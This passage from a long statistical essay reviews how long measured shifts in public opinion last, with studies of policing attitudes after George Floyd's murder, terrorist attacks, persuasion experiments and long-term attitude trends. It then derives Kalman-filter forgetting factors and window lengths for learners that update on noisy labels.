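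The remedy is less efficient than maximum likelihood when the trend moves a lot, and it depends on the rest of the model being right. Buncic (2021), in *Econometric issues with Laubach and Williams’ estimates of the natural rate*, argues that a well-known series of interest-rate estimates used the remedy on a misspecified model, so it could not recover the ratio the researchers wanted. *An Alternative Estimation Method of a Time-Varying Parameter Model* (2017) proposes a least-squares method that makes the chance of pile-up negligible.

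### Tests for permanent shocks

Many analysts first test whether φ equals 1 (a unit root) and then choose a model to match. Most of these tests, like the augmented Dickey–Fuller test, treat shocks as permanent unless the data clearly show otherwise, and short series rarely do. Webb, Linn and Lebo (2020), in *Beyond the Unit Root Question*, note that with φ = 0.85 and 50 observations, even the best test rejects a unit root less than 20% of the time. The true half-life is only 4.3 periods, but an analyst who treated the test as decisive would usually conclude that it is infinite.

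In the nuclear power series, for example, the estimated φ of about 0.7 implies a half-life of two quarters, but with 31 quarterly readings a test could not reject a unit root.

Different tests can also give conflicting results for the same series. Webb and colleagues examined the yearly share of House votes won by the American president from 1953 to 2006, which appears to move around an average of 69%. A Dickey–Fuller test rejected a unit root with no lags but not with one. Another family of tests supported a stable average, while the result of a test that assumes a stable average from the start depended on a technical setting. Researchers have treated shocks to presidential approval, consumer sentiment and the public's general policy mood as permanent in some studies and fading in others.

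Theory offers only limited help because a percentage must stay between 0 and 100, so its variance cannot grow forever as a random walk's does, but it can stay within those limits for decades and still be very close to a random walk. *Near-integrated data and the analysis of political relationships* finds that in samples of ordinary length, such series behave like ones with a unit root.

It is better to carry the uncertainty about φ into the results than to decide beforehand whether the series has a unit root. Webb and colleagues do this for the long-run effect of one variable on another, using critical values that cover both stationary and unit-root series. *Long-run confidence* (Nieman and Peterson 2026) uses a Bayesian estimator with a partly informative prior to estimate similar effects in short series. A prior can strongly influence the estimate when data are scarce, so a persistence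 study that uses one should show how the half-life changes under another reasonable prior.

### Smoothed, averaged and altered data

Poll averages are convenient because they have no gaps, but averaging creates persistence. Suppose opinion never changes and an analyst takes a seven-day moving average of daily polls. Neighbouring averages share six of their seven polls, so their autocorrelation is 6/7, or 0.86. This implies a half-life of 4.5 days even though there were no shocks. A 14-day average would give 9.4 days. Using estimates from a local level model as data causes a similar problem, and filling gaps with straight lines between polls also makes a series look more persistent. Fitting the persistence model directly to the original polls, with their dates and sample sizes, avoids these problems.

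Averaging over separate months also makes shocks look more persistent, though the effect is less obvious because no poll counts twice. If φ is 0.95 a day, 21% of a shock remains after 30 days, but the correlation between neighbouring 30-day averages is 0.41 because the end of one month is close to the start of the next. Reading 0.41 as a monthly φ gives a half-life of 23 days instead of 13.5. In a random walk, monthly averaging produces a correlation of about 0.25 between one month's change and the next, so opinion seems to keep moving in the same direction after a shock. A model that works in days and treats each monthly figure as an average of daily levels avoids both errors.

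A permanent change in question wording or interview method can raise the estimated persistence, as a real break in opinion can, unless the model gives each version its own level. Wording can also affect persistence even when the method never changes. In the 1990s, researchers studying party identification disputed whether Gallup's question, which asks about party "as of today", picks up more short-lived movement than questions about how people generally see themselves. A half-life estimated with one wording may therefore not apply to the other.

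A half-life for the public may not describe individuals either. Green and Yoon (2002), in *Reconciling Individual and Aggregate Evidence Concerning Partisan Stability*, used three panel surveys. They concluded that individuals respond to outside events in similar ways, return quickly to their usual level of party attachment and seldom change that level. But party identification across the electorate returns slowly after each disturbance. These findings count against the claim that differences between voters explain long memory in partisanship.

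### Choosing series because they jumped

Researchers often study a series because it contains a striking jump. An extreme reading is more likely than others to contain a large error in the same direction, so the next reading will probably be less extreme even if opinion has not changed.

Suppose a long run of polls has established the baseline, real changes are permanent with a standard deviation of 2 points (a variance of 4), and each poll has a sampling variance of 2.5. If a poll reads 6 points above the baseline, the expected real change is 6 × 4/(4 + 2.5) = 3.7 points, so the next poll should read 3.7 points above the baseline. The shock would appear to have faded by 38% between the two polls, even though the real change had not faded at all.

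Choosing shifts because they are historically famous can cause the opposite error. Political realignments are famous partly because they lasted, so a sample of them leaves out similar shifts that soon reversed. Selecting series with a statistical test can also bias the estimate. Lopez and colleagues started with 16 exchange rates and, to exclude series with structural breaks, kept only the nine for which a test rejected a unit root. This may also have excluded some of the most persistent series, which would make their median half-life too short for the full group.

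It is safer for researchers to choose events by a rule that does not depend on the polls, such as including every party convention or every shooting above a given number of deaths. If a jump in one poll prompted the study, they should estimate the jump's size from other polls.

### Reporting the whole response

A persistence study should report the share of a shock that remains at several horizons, with an interval for each. The table does this for the earlier example with 100 readings and an estimated φ of 0.93, using the 90% interval from 0.85 to 1.

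| Periods after the shock | Lower limit | Estimate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 93% | 100% |
| 10 | 20% | 48% | 100% |
| 30 | 0.8% | 11% | 100% |

The data provide information about a shock's effect in the next period but almost none about its effect in the thirtieth. Reporting a single half-life of 9.6 periods would hide that difference. Averaging the half-life across simulations would be no better, because one simulation with φ = 1 makes the average infinite.

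The usual formulas for such intervals can fail. Müller and Watson (2016) cite several studies showing that standard measures of forecast uncertainty break down at long horizons when φ is close to 1. One alternative is local projection, which regresses opinion h periods later directly on current opinion instead of estimating φ and raising it to the power h. Montiel Olea and Plagborg-Møller (2020), in *Local Projection Inference is Simpler*, prove that, with suitable controls for earlier values, local projection gives reliable confidence intervals for highly persistent data and at long horizons. Polling error still shrinks the estimated responses, and controlling for earlier polls makes this worse because they predict much of current opinion but none of the current poll's error.

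Intervals from one model also leave out the uncertainty about which model is right. A shock that decays with a single half-life and one that is partly permanent can look alike for a month and then diverge, as in the earlier 10-point example. A study that makes claims about horizons longer than its data can test should therefore report the response under both models.

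## How long measured shifts in attitudes have lasted

Most published estimates of how long attitude shifts last come from comparing surveys taken before and after an event, or from questioning the participants in an experiment a second time. These methods are simpler than state-space models. State-space estimates, such as the earlier ones for opposition to nuclear power and expectations about business conditions, are rare. Studies of events and persuasion mostly publish figures for a few dates, and converting these to a half-life requires assuming a shape for the decay.

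### Race and policing after George Floyd's murder

On 25 May 2020 a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, an unarmed Black man. About 4,700 demonstrations had taken place across the United States by the end of June. The Nationscape project was already surveying Americans every week, so it measured their attitudes just before and just after the murder.

The Voter Study Group's *Racing Apart* (2021) uses these surveys for simple before-and-after comparisons. One measure is the net favourability of the police, the percentage of people with a favourable view minus the percentage with an unfavourable one. The table gives it for the two weeks before the murder, the first reading afterwards, and the last surveys (12 January to 3 February 2021).

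| Group | Before | First reading after | Early 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | +43 | +20 | +43 |
| Democrats | +32 | +3 | +27 |
| Independents | +31 | +19 | +35 |
| Republicans | +63 | +43 | +68 |

For the public as a whole, none of the shift remained after eight months, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans had grown from 31 points to 41. Republicans had largely returned to their earlier views by the start of August. Democrats' ratings kept falling until mid-June, when they reached −12, and then recovered more slowly. If their recovery was geometric, its half-life was about ten weeks. Alternatively, the remaining five points could be a lasting change, in which case the rest of the drop faded faster.

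A stable national average can also hide lasting changes in opposite directions. The share of Democrats who agreed that slavery and discrimination have made it hard for Black people to get ahead rose from 62% to 70% after the murder, and was still 67% in early 2021. Among Republicans, the share hardly changed at first, but by early 2021 it had fallen from 34% to 26%. The national figure rose from 47% to 52% and then returned to its starting level, so the estimates from a model of that figure alone would show the shock fading completely.

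Pew Research Center's *Views of Race, Policing and Black Lives Matter* (2025) tracks support for the Black Lives Matter movement over a longer period. Support was 67% in June 2020, 55% that September, 51% in 2023 and 52% in February 2025. Treating the series as a trend plus a transient suggests a trend of about 51.5% and a transient of 15.5 points in June 2020. About 3.5 points of the transient, or 23%, remained three months later, which implies a half-life of six weeks. If each poll had about 5,000 respondents, as the 2025 poll did, sampling error in the later readings widens the estimate to between four and eight weeks.

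This calculation assumes that the trend did not move between 2020 and 2023. If the trend was at 55% in 2020 and fell later, the transient had already disappeared by September.

Pew's figures begin after the murder, so they do not show how much of the rise in support lasted. Another firm, Civiqs, recorded a rise from 45% to 53%, but its 45% cannot serve as the baseline for Pew's series because the two firms' readings are not comparable. Combining them would imply a rise of 22 points, of which 7 lasted, while Civiqs recorded a rise of only 8 points.

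The temporary reaction in 2020 came on top of a slow change in racial attitudes that had been under way for years. In a survey that interviewed the same people repeatedly, the share who agreed that Black people have gotten less than they deserve rose from 20% in 2011 to 45% in 2020, mostly because Democrats and independents changed their views. The Voter Study Group attributes little of the change since 2016 to George Floyd's murder and the protests that followed.

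Some reactions lasted longer than the shift in views of the police. In Gallup's surveys, the share of people who named racism or race relations among the country's most important problems rose from 3.6% in May 2020 to 16.5% in June. It then declined, but in the spring of 2021 it was still above its May 2020 level.

None of these comparisons has a control group. The Voter Study Group links the fading to a decline in news coverage that began around 10 June and to politicians' return to partisan disagreement. The police shooting of Jacob Blake in August and the presidential election fell within the eight months, and the surveys cannot separate their effects from the fading of the first reaction.

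### Terrorist attacks

Estimates of how long terrorist attacks affect public attitudes range from less than two weeks to more than four months. *The effect of terrorist attacks on attitudes and its duration* (Turkoglu and Chadefaux, 2022) used surveys from 30 European democracies between 2002 and 2017 to compare people interviewed around successful attacks with people interviewed around failed ones, such as when a bomb did not explode. Terrorists choose where and when to attack, but whether an attack succeeds is largely a matter of chance, so the comparison avoids most of the differences between places that terrorists attack and places they do not.

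Turkoglu and Chadefaux found that a successful attack lowered life satisfaction by about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 10, and that the effect was statistically significant for 11 days. They found no significant effect on attitudes towards the government or immigrants.

Bove, Efthyvoulou and Pickard (2024), in *Are the effects of terrorism short-lived?*, used monthly surveys of about 1,300 people in Britain to examine attitudes after three deadly attacks: the London bombings of July 2005, the attack on Glasgow airport in 2007 and the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013. The share of people who thought the risk of terrorism was getting worse rose from 52% to over 75% in the first few days. It remained above its earlier level up to 120 days after the attacks.

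Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic (2021), in *Wait and see?*, studied only the London bombings, which happened during interviews for the 2005 British Social Attitudes Survey. They combined questions about identity cards, monitoring of emails and bans on protest into an index of support for limiting privacy. They built a second index, on legal rights, from questions about detention, torture and trial without a jury. Neither index changed significantly in the first week. After that week, support for limiting privacy was 18.8% above its earlier level until early August, and 19.6% above it from early August until November. The corresponding figures for legal rights were 21.0% and 13.6%.

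| Study | Attitude | Comparison | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkoglu and Chadefaux | Life satisfaction | Successful and failed attacks | 11 days |
| Bove and colleagues | Perceived risk of terrorism | Before and after three attacks | Up to 120 days |
| Epifanio and colleagues | Support for limits on rights | Before and after one attack | From the second week to November |

How long a shift lasts depends partly on which attitude is measured. Life satisfaction depends on health, money, family and many other things, so an attack soon has little influence on it compared with everything else. A question about the risk of terrorism measures the reaction to the attack directly. Attitudes can also change in different ways after the same attack. Epifanio and colleagues found that support for aggressive military action and trust in other people rose in the first week after the London bombings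 and then fell back, while support for limiting rights grew.

How long the effect lasted also varied by attack. Bove and colleagues found that the London bombings raised perceived risk for the whole four months. After the Glasgow attack and the Rigby murder, perceived risk returned to or near its earlier level once the first month was over. Averaging the three attacks gives a partly lasting reaction, which none of them produced. Three attacks are too few to show that deadlier attacks have longer effects, and Turkoglu and Chadefaux found that the number of casualties made no significant difference to the effects they measured.

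Using failed attacks as the comparison also changes the result, because people react to them too. Bove and colleagues looked at three foiled plots against aircraft. Perceived risk rose about 60% as much as after the deadly attacks in the first week, and about a quarter as much in the rest of the first month. Subtracting that reaction would remove more than half of the first-week effect but a much smaller share of the later effect, distorting both the size and the timing.

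The figure of 11 days also needs care because Turkoglu and Chadefaux estimated the average effect over the first day, the first two days, and so on up to 30 days. If the effect has a half-life of five days, the effect on the eleventh day is 25% of the first day's, but the average over the 11 days is 55% of the first day's. The last day on which such an average is statistically significant depends on the sample size as well as the decay, so it is not an estimate of how long the effect lasts.

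The British question about risk is whether the risk is getting better or worse, so it could make a lasting change look temporary. People who decided in July that Britain had become more dangerous, and still thought so in November, might then answer "the same".

The delayed reaction in the 2005 survey is harder to fit into a model of fading shocks. The first-week comparison included only about 250 people who answered the relevant questions, and the estimated effect on the privacy index was 0.24, with a 95% interval from −0.11 to 0.59. In the following weeks the estimate was 0.59, and Epifanio and colleagues report that the increase was statistically significant. Measured from the first week, persistence would be about 250%, which a model combining a trend and a transient with uncorrelated shocks cannot produce.

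The growth may also have been a response to later events. Newspapers turned from describing the bombings to discussing counter-terrorism policy, four more bombers failed in an attempt to attack London on 21 July, and the prime minister announced new security measures in a speech on 5 August. Epifanio and colleagues found no sign that the speech or the failed attack changed opinion, and they think the media had more influence. The estimates for later months therefore combine the lasting effect of the bombings with the effect of the debate that followed. They also rest mainly on interviews from August and September, since few took place after that.

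### Persuasion experiments

Experiments avoid the missing baseline. Researchers randomly assign some people to read or watch something, and the effect is the difference between their answers and those of a control group. Repeating the comparison at a second interview measures how much of the effect remains, even if national opinion has moved in the meantime.

*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock 2017) reports 18 survey experiments with 60 comparisons between a treatment and a control group. Fifteen used participants from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and three used nationally representative samples. Participants answered the same questions immediately and again about 10 days later. On average, 44% of the initial effect remained, with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

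Persistence varied widely around the average. Research results on whether the death penalty deters crime kept 93% of their effect. Describing gun control as a matter of public safety or of individual rights had a clear effect at first, but none after 10 days.

Coppock expected this kind of difference because some treatments only make people give more weight to something they already believe, while others give them new information. He classified each experiment by how long he expected its effect to last, in most cases before he had the results. The average persistence was 18% where he expected little, 34% where he expected a moderate amount and 58% where he expected a lot. Larger initial effects did not last longer than smaller ones.

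Coppock chose many of the experiments because the original studies had shown large effects. He measured both the immediate and later effects in new samples, however, which avoids the selection bias described earlier. He could measure persistence only among people who returned for the second interview.

A single follow-up cannot show how the effect will continue. If a share s of the effect is permanent and the rest fades geometrically, the share left after 10 days is

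s + (1 − s)φ^10

This equation has two unknowns, and the experiment gives one number. The table shows three combinations that all leave 44% after 10 days.

| Permanent share | Half-life of the rest | Left after 10 days | Left after 30 days | Left after 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.4 days | 44% | 9% | 0.03% |
| 20% | 5.8 days | 44% | 22% | 20% |
| 40% | 2.6 days | 44% | 40% | 40% |

More participants would make the 44% more precise but would not rule out any of these rows. A third interview can rule some out, and one of the 18 experiments included one. Its participants read newspaper opinion pieces on subjects such as climate change and a flat tax. After 10 days, 52.1% of the effect remained. If the effect had decayed with a single half-life, 14% would have remained after 30 days, but 50.0% did.

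The simplest explanation is that about half of the effect lasted, while the rest had a half-life of roughly two days. However, 30 days is too short to show that any of the effect is permanent. If the part left after 10 days had a half-life of one year, 50.2% of the original effect would have remained at the third interview, which is almost exactly what Coppock found. Given the standard error of 2.4 points, a half-life of just over three months is also possible.

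Political advertising seems to have a similar mixture of effects. *How Quickly We Forget* (2013) examined advertising in the 2000 presidential election and in state and local contests in 2006. Most of the advertising's effect decayed quickly, but part of the effect in the presidential campaign lasted at least six weeks. In the 2006 elections, the immediate effect was larger but faded faster and more completely. The paper's explanation is that people use some messages only while they remember them, but use others to update a general impression, which remains after they have forgotten the message.

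In other experiments that Coppock reviews, persistence ranged from almost none to complete. A news story that presented the enlargement of the European Union as a matter of political strategy raised cynicism by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, but a week later the effect was 0.02 points. A story in favour of regulating hog farms raised support by 24.1 points compared with an opposing story, and the difference was 25.2 points three weeks later.

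Single experiments often give very imprecise estimates of persistence. In a 2021 experiment, people who watched a clip from the news channel MSNBC about large technology companies wanted to break up 0.49 more of them, on average, than people who watched a cooking clip. A week later the difference was 0.23, or 47% of the original effect. The 95% interval for the later figure ran from 0.05 to 0.40, so between 11% and 83% of the effect could have remained, even if the first figure were exact.

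### Attitudes that change over decades

Experiments last weeks, so evidence about longer periods has to come from surveys that repeat the same questions for decades. Rosenfeld (2017), in *Moving a Mountain*, analysed 483 attitude questions from the General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults that began in 1972. Each question had appeared at least three times over at least ten years. He fitted a straight line to the answers to each question. The median change was 0.24 percentage points a year, and 95% of the changes were smaller than 0.97 points a year. In another long-running survey, the American National Election Studies, the median change across 187 questions was 0.27 points a year.

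The change in support for same-sex marriage was far outside this range. Support rose by 1.76 points a year, from 11.6% in 1988 to 59.2% in 2016, the largest total change in the General Social Survey. Opinion on abortion was more typical. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought that a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to have a legal abortion, compared with 43.9% in 2016.

These figures give a rough estimate of the size of the permanent shocks in a state-space model. The median question changed by 5.4 points between its first and last readings, which were 25 years apart on average. A random walk would typically move that far if its yearly steps had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, or its daily steps about 0.08 points. The daily figure is close to the 0.05 points in the earlier trend-plus-transient example and much smaller than the 0.3 points in the first Kalman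 filter example.

In the same random walk, a rise of 47.5 points over 28 years would be more than five standard deviations, so the same variance would not fit both the typical question and same-sex marriage. The model for same-sex marriage needs a drift, or steady movement in one direction.

Opinion can change sharply within a period even when its average rate of change is slow. Rosenfeld notes that his measure understates changes that later reversed. In 1963 the share of Americans who named civil rights or race as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% to 50%, but by 1965 it was below 20%. A straight line fitted to the whole period would barely show the jump.

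### Three kinds of issue

Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues (2021), in *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, studied 27 issues with opinion series spanning at least 40 years. The underlying theory divides issues into three kinds by whether the parties regularly disagree about them and whether opinion keeps moving in one direction.

| Kind of issue | Examples | Usual movement of opinion |
|---|---|---|
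| The parties regularly disagree | Taxes, health care, the size of government | Away from the president's party |
| The parties disagree briefly or not at all | Space travel, science, Social Security | No regular direction |
| Equality | Rights of Black people, women and gay people | Towards equality for decades |

Political scientists call the first pattern thermostatic. Suppose people's ideal level of government spending never changes. More people will still say the government should spend less when Democrats hold the presidency and spending rises, and more will say it should spend more when Republicans cut spending. Their answers change because policy has changed, or because they assume it has.

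*Beyond the Thermostat*, an earlier working paper by Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, tested this by measuring how far opinion moved each year towards or away from the president's party. Of 21 series on issues where the parties regularly disagree, 20 moved away on average, about half of them significantly. For the economy as a whole, the average was 0.79 points a year. Only four of the ten series on less partisan issues moved away, none significantly. The evidence is weaker than 20 out of 21 suggests, because some series overlap. For example, one covers abortion and another covers privacy, including abortion. The researchers also sorted the issues into kinds partly by judgement.

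On thermostatic issues, how long a shift lasts depends on elections, so a half-life is the wrong way to describe it. At 0.79 points a year, opinion on the economy would move by about six points during an eight-year presidency and then begin to move back under a president of the other party. A half-life estimated from a period with long presidencies would be too long for a period with short ones.

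Opinion on equality kept moving in the same direction under both parties. Support rose by 0.35 points a year for racial equality, 0.44 for women's equality and 0.68 for gay rights. Coggins and colleagues treat these as real changes in what people want that a change of government does not reverse.

### Stable individuals in a changing population

Public opinion can change lastingly even if no individual permanently changes their mind. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) compares two models of how individuals' attitudes behave over time. In the active updating model, people lastingly revise their views when they meet new information. In the settled dispositions model, people form a baseline early in life, and their later answers vary around it without changing it.

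Repeated interviews with the same people can help distinguish settled dispositions from attitudes that people keep updating. If dispositions are settled, answers four years apart should be as strongly correlated as answers two years apart, since both reflect the same baseline. If people update, the correlation should weaken as the gap grows, because more revisions have accumulated.

Kiley and Vaisey applied a model that combines both accounts to 183 questions on attitudes and behaviour, using General Social Survey panels from 2006 to 2014. The results were mixed but fitted the settled dispositions account somewhat better. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) then analysed more than 500 questions with structural equation models, which, like state-space models, allow for measurement error. They found stronger evidence for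 settled dispositions.

But people in these panels were interviewed only three times, and slow change is hard to see over such a short period. Suppose that answers two years apart have a correlation of 0.60 and that revisions weaken it by 2% for every additional two years. The correlation would be 0.59 after four years, which is almost impossible to distinguish from 0.60 in an ordinary sample, and 0.50 after 20 years.

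Lersch (2023), in *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course*, used six long-running panels. He argues that short panels led earlier researchers to conclude that lasting change is rare in adulthood, although other work had found changes after major life transitions. His model allows for both a strong influence from early life and continued change afterwards.

Researchers disagree about both whether adults' attitudes change at all and how much they change. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* measured the amount of change using 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries. Change within individuals was common but generally small, so most of the lasting differences between people already existed when the surveys began.

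Even if individuals mostly return to their baselines, public opinion can change permanently as generations replace one another. If adult life lasts 60 years, young people replace about 1.7% of the adult population each year. If these new adults are 30 points more favourable to a policy than the people who die, support rises by 0.5 points a year, twice the median rate in Rosenfeld's data. An event might also move everyone by five points for a month. A state-space model of the national figures would correctly estimate a transient with a short half-life and a trend with an upward drift, but it would not show that the trend came from new adults rather than from people changing their minds.

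Generational replacement cannot explain all of the change in attitudes to equality. Coggins and colleagues separated differences between generations from change within them. Opinion within each generation became more favourable to the civil rights movement by 1.31 points a year on a question about whether the movement was pushing too fast. The corresponding change on a question about women's role in society was 0.63 points a year. The differences between generations were also large, though the raw averages exaggerate them because most interviews with the oldest generations took place in earlier, less liberal years.

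Same-sex marriage is the clearest case of adults changing their minds. Even if everyone who died had opposed it and every new adult had supported it, replacing 1.7% of adults each year would have raised support by 1.7 points a year, slightly less than the actual rise of 1.76 points. The real differences between generations were much smaller, so most of the rise must have come from people who were already adults.

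## Converting an estimated model into a forgetting factor or a window

A fitted state-space model implies how quickly to forget old data, because the Kalman filter gives every past observation a weight. In the local level model, where opinion follows a random walk and polls measure it with noise, these weights are the same as those of a learner with forgetting factor λ. The model's two variances therefore determine λ.

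### The steady gain

When polls of equal size arrive at regular intervals, the filter's gain K settles at a constant value. Let Q be the variance of one day's shock, R the error variance of a poll, and P the variance of the forecast just before a poll arrives. The poll reduces that variance by KP, and the next day's shock adds Q. In the steady state the two amounts are equal:

KP = Q

Since K = P/(P + R), P equals KR/(1 − K). Substituting this and writing q for Q/R gives

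K² = q(1 − K)

which has one positive solution:

K = (−q + √(q² + 4q))/2

In the earlier Kalman filter example, with daily shocks of 0.3 points and daily polls of 1,000 people, Q was 0.09 and R was 2.5, so q is 0.036 and K is 0.17.

Each update replaces the old estimate with (1 − K) times the old estimate plus K times the new reading. Applying this rule over and over gives

estimate = K[y(t) + (1 − K)y(t − 1) + (1 − K)²y(t − 2) + …]

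A reading's weight falls by a factor of 1 − K with every new poll, so

λ = 1 − K and memory length = 1/K

Here λ is 0.83 and the memory length is about 6 polls. Shephard (2013), in *Martingale unobserved component models*, derives the same weights and measures memory by how long a weight takes to fall to a tenth of its starting value. In this example, that takes 12 polls.

In the 1950s Milton Friedman used an exponentially weighted average of past income to represent what consumers expect to earn. John Muth showed in 1960 that such an average is the best forecast when the series is a random walk observed with independent noise. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* derives this result with the Kalman filter. In its numerical example, shocks with a standard deviation of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5 give a gain of 0.18. Lang (1987), in *Herman Wold on Optimal Properties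 of Exponentially Weighed Forecasts*, showed that Muth's finding was a special case of a result in Wold's 1938 doctoral thesis.

λ also appears in the day-to-day changes of the polls. Pollock, in *The Integrated Moving-Average Model IMA(1, 1)*, shows that neighbouring changes have a correlation of −λ/(1 + λ²). This is a poor way to estimate λ when opinion moves slowly. The correlation is −0.491 in the example and would be −0.5 if opinion never moved, while a year of daily polls measures it with a standard error of about 0.04. Maximum likelihood does better, particularly when the analyst can take R from the sample sizes.

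### The cost of a wrong memory

With a forgetting factor λ, a learner's estimate contains noise, from averaging a limited number of readings, and lag, from using old ones. The variances of these two errors are

noise: R(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

lag: Qλ²/(1 − λ²)

The table gives both for the example, rounded to two decimals.

| λ | Memory, in polls | Noise | Lag | Total error variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
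| 0.50 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.86 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 | 4.43 | 4.45 |

With λ = 0.99 the error variance is 4.45, compared with 2.5 for a single poll, so a learner would do better to use only the latest poll.

Smaller mistakes do much less harm. When q is small, K is close to √q, and a memory that is twice or half the ideal length raises the error variance by about 25%. In this example, where q is not so small, the increase is about a third. A memory four times too long or too short roughly doubles the error variance. The best memory length is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the shocks, so a designer needs to know that standard deviation only to within a factor of about two.

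An estimate of exactly zero is a much bigger problem. Maximum likelihood often produces one when a trend moves slowly, as Stock and Watson's figures showed. Taken literally, it makes K zero and λ equal to 1. The learner then never discounts old data, and its error grows without limit if opinion does follow a random walk.

A designer who doesn't know the right memory length can run several at once. Wang, Goude and Yao (2026), in *Hedging Memory Horizons for Non-Stationary Prediction via Online Aggregation*, used 15 forgetting factors with memory lengths from 20 to 5,000 observations, plus a version with no forgetting. An outer rule gave more weight to the versions that would have improved past forecasts. Each memory length was a constant multiple of the one before. This spacing covers the range with few versions, because a slightly wrong length adds little error. On French electricity demand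 from 2019 to January 2021, the method's root mean square error was 34.7% lower than that of the same outer rule applied only to the original forecasts. Because those forecasts were not adapted, the comparison shows the benefit of adapting at all and doesn't isolate the benefit of using several memory lengths instead of one.

### The best window

In the local level model, the error variance of a sliding window of n polls is

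R/n + Q(n − 1)(2n − 1)/(6n)

The first term is noise and the second is lag. Their sum is smallest when n is close to √(3/q), which is about 9 polls in the example. The error variance is then 0.50, which is 17% higher than the filter's 0.43. When q is very small, the difference is about 15%.

*Some properties of a simple moving average when applied to forecasting* (Johnston, Boyland and colleagues, 1999) reports a much smaller penalty, typically less than 3%. Johnston and colleagues measured the error in forecasting a future reading, whereas the 17% applies to the error in estimating the level of opinion. The error in forecasting the next poll also includes that poll's own error and one more day's shock. Adding these to both figures gives 3.09 for the window and 3.02 for the filter, a difference of 2.4%. Johnston and colleagues suggest that such a small difference may explain why empirical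 comparisons of the two methods had been inconclusive.

Developers who choose λ by testing how well a learner predicts new labels have the same difficulty. A single yes-or-no label is much noisier than a poll of 1,000 people, so even a large improvement in the estimated level hardly changes prediction accuracy.

### A short memory for permanent shocks

Every shock in the local level model is permanent, yet the best memory in the example is only six days. In the table, the size of the shocks varies while the polling stays fixed at one poll of 1,000 people a day. A shock standard deviation of 0.08 points is roughly what Rosenfeld's median attitude question implied.

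| Standard deviation of daily shocks | Half-life of a shock | λ | Memory, in days | Best window, in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | infinite | 0.97 | 32 | 55 |
| 0.08 points | infinite | 0.95 | 20 | 34 |
| 0.3 points | infinite | 0.83 | 6 | 9 |
| 1 point | infinite | 0.54 | 2 | 3 |

The half-life is the same in every row, while the best memory ranges from two days to a month. The best memory also changes when the measurements get worse, even if opinion behaves identically. With shocks of 0.3 points, reducing the poll size from 1,000 people to 250 raises the best memory from 6 days to 11.

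In this model, forgetting depends on how much opinion changes relative to the noise. Last month's poll becomes less useful because new shocks have arrived since, not because the shocks it recorded have faded. The half-life rule described at the start, which sets λ equal to φ, would give λ = 1 in every row.

### When shocks fade towards a known average

Suppose instead that opinion follows a first-order autoregression around an average the learner already knows. *The Kalman Filter*, a chapter in an online statistics text, gives the steps for this case. The filter first multiplies yesterday's estimated distance from the average by φ, then moves the result towards the new reading by a share K of the gap. Writing everything as a distance from the average,

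new estimate = φ(1 − K) × old estimate + K × new reading

Each step back in time now multiplies a reading's weight by φ(1 − K). The learner discounts an old reading both because part of what it recorded has faded (φ) and because newer readings have partly replaced it (1 − K). The half-life of the weights is therefore always shorter than the half-life of the shocks.

The next table assumes that φ = 0.95, which gives shocks a half-life of 13.5 days, and that opinion varies around its average with a standard deviation of 2 points. The last column is the combined weight of all the polls in the estimate, and the rest goes to the known average.

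| People polled each day | Gain | Half-life of the weights | Combined weight of the polls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 1.7 days | 89% |
| 100 | 0.08 | 5.0 days | 64% |
| 10 | 0.014 | 10.6 days | 22% |
| 1 | 0.0016 | 13.1 days | 3% |

The rule λ = φ is nearly right only in the last row, where the data are so poor that the best estimate is almost entirely the known average. An ordinary forgetting factor does not use that average. Its weights on the data always add up to 100%, but in that row they should add up to only 3%.

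### From polls to labels

The ratio q depends on both opinion and how it is measured, so an estimate of q from polls does not apply to a learner that gets its data in another way. A poll series can supply the variance of true change if people's answers to the poll and to the learner reflect the same attitude. The amount of noise and the rate at which data arrive have to come from the learner's own records.

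Let s² be the variance of true change per day, v the noise variance of one label and r the number of labels per day. The average of a day's labels has a noise variance of v/r, so q is rs²/v. When drift is slow, K is close to √q, which gives

memory in days ≈ √(v/(r·s²))

The best window is about 1.7 times as long.

A yes-or-no label is a poll of one person, so its variance is 50 × 50 = 2,500 if the public is evenly split. The table assumes that opinion follows a random walk that typically moves 1 point in a year, so s² is 1/365. It gives the best memory at several label rates and the standard error of the resulting estimate.

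| Labels per day | Memory, in days | Memory, in labels | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 955 | 1.6 points |
| 10 | 302 | 3,020 | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 96 | 9,550 | 0.5 points |
| 1,000 | 30 | 30,200 | 0.3 points |

A learner that receives more labels a day should use a window that covers fewer days but more labels. With one label a day, it needs nearly three years of data to average out the noise, even though opinion moves during that time. With 1,000 a day, a month is enough. A hundredfold increase in the daily number of labels cuts the standard error only to about a third, whereas it would cut it to a tenth if opinion were fixed.

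The label rate also determines what a given λ means. At 100 labels a day, the best λ is about 0.99 per day, which is 0.9999 per label. If traffic then grows tenfold and the developers leave the per-label factor unchanged, the memory in days shrinks to a tenth, when it should shrink only to about a third. Copying a factor from another system can cause larger errors. A λ of 0.95 suits a daily poll of 1,000 people on the median attitude question, but applied to single yes-or-no labels it gives a memory of 20 labels and a standard error of 8 points.

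These calculations assume that label errors are independent. If all of a day's labels share an error, perhaps because they come from the same small group of people, collecting more labels doesn't average it out. A shared daily error with a standard deviation of 2 points would keep the best memory above 38 days at any label rate, provided the error is independent from day to day. A shared error that lasts for weeks looks like a change in opinion, as does a temporary shift in who answers a poll.

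### Measuring noise and drift in a learner's own data

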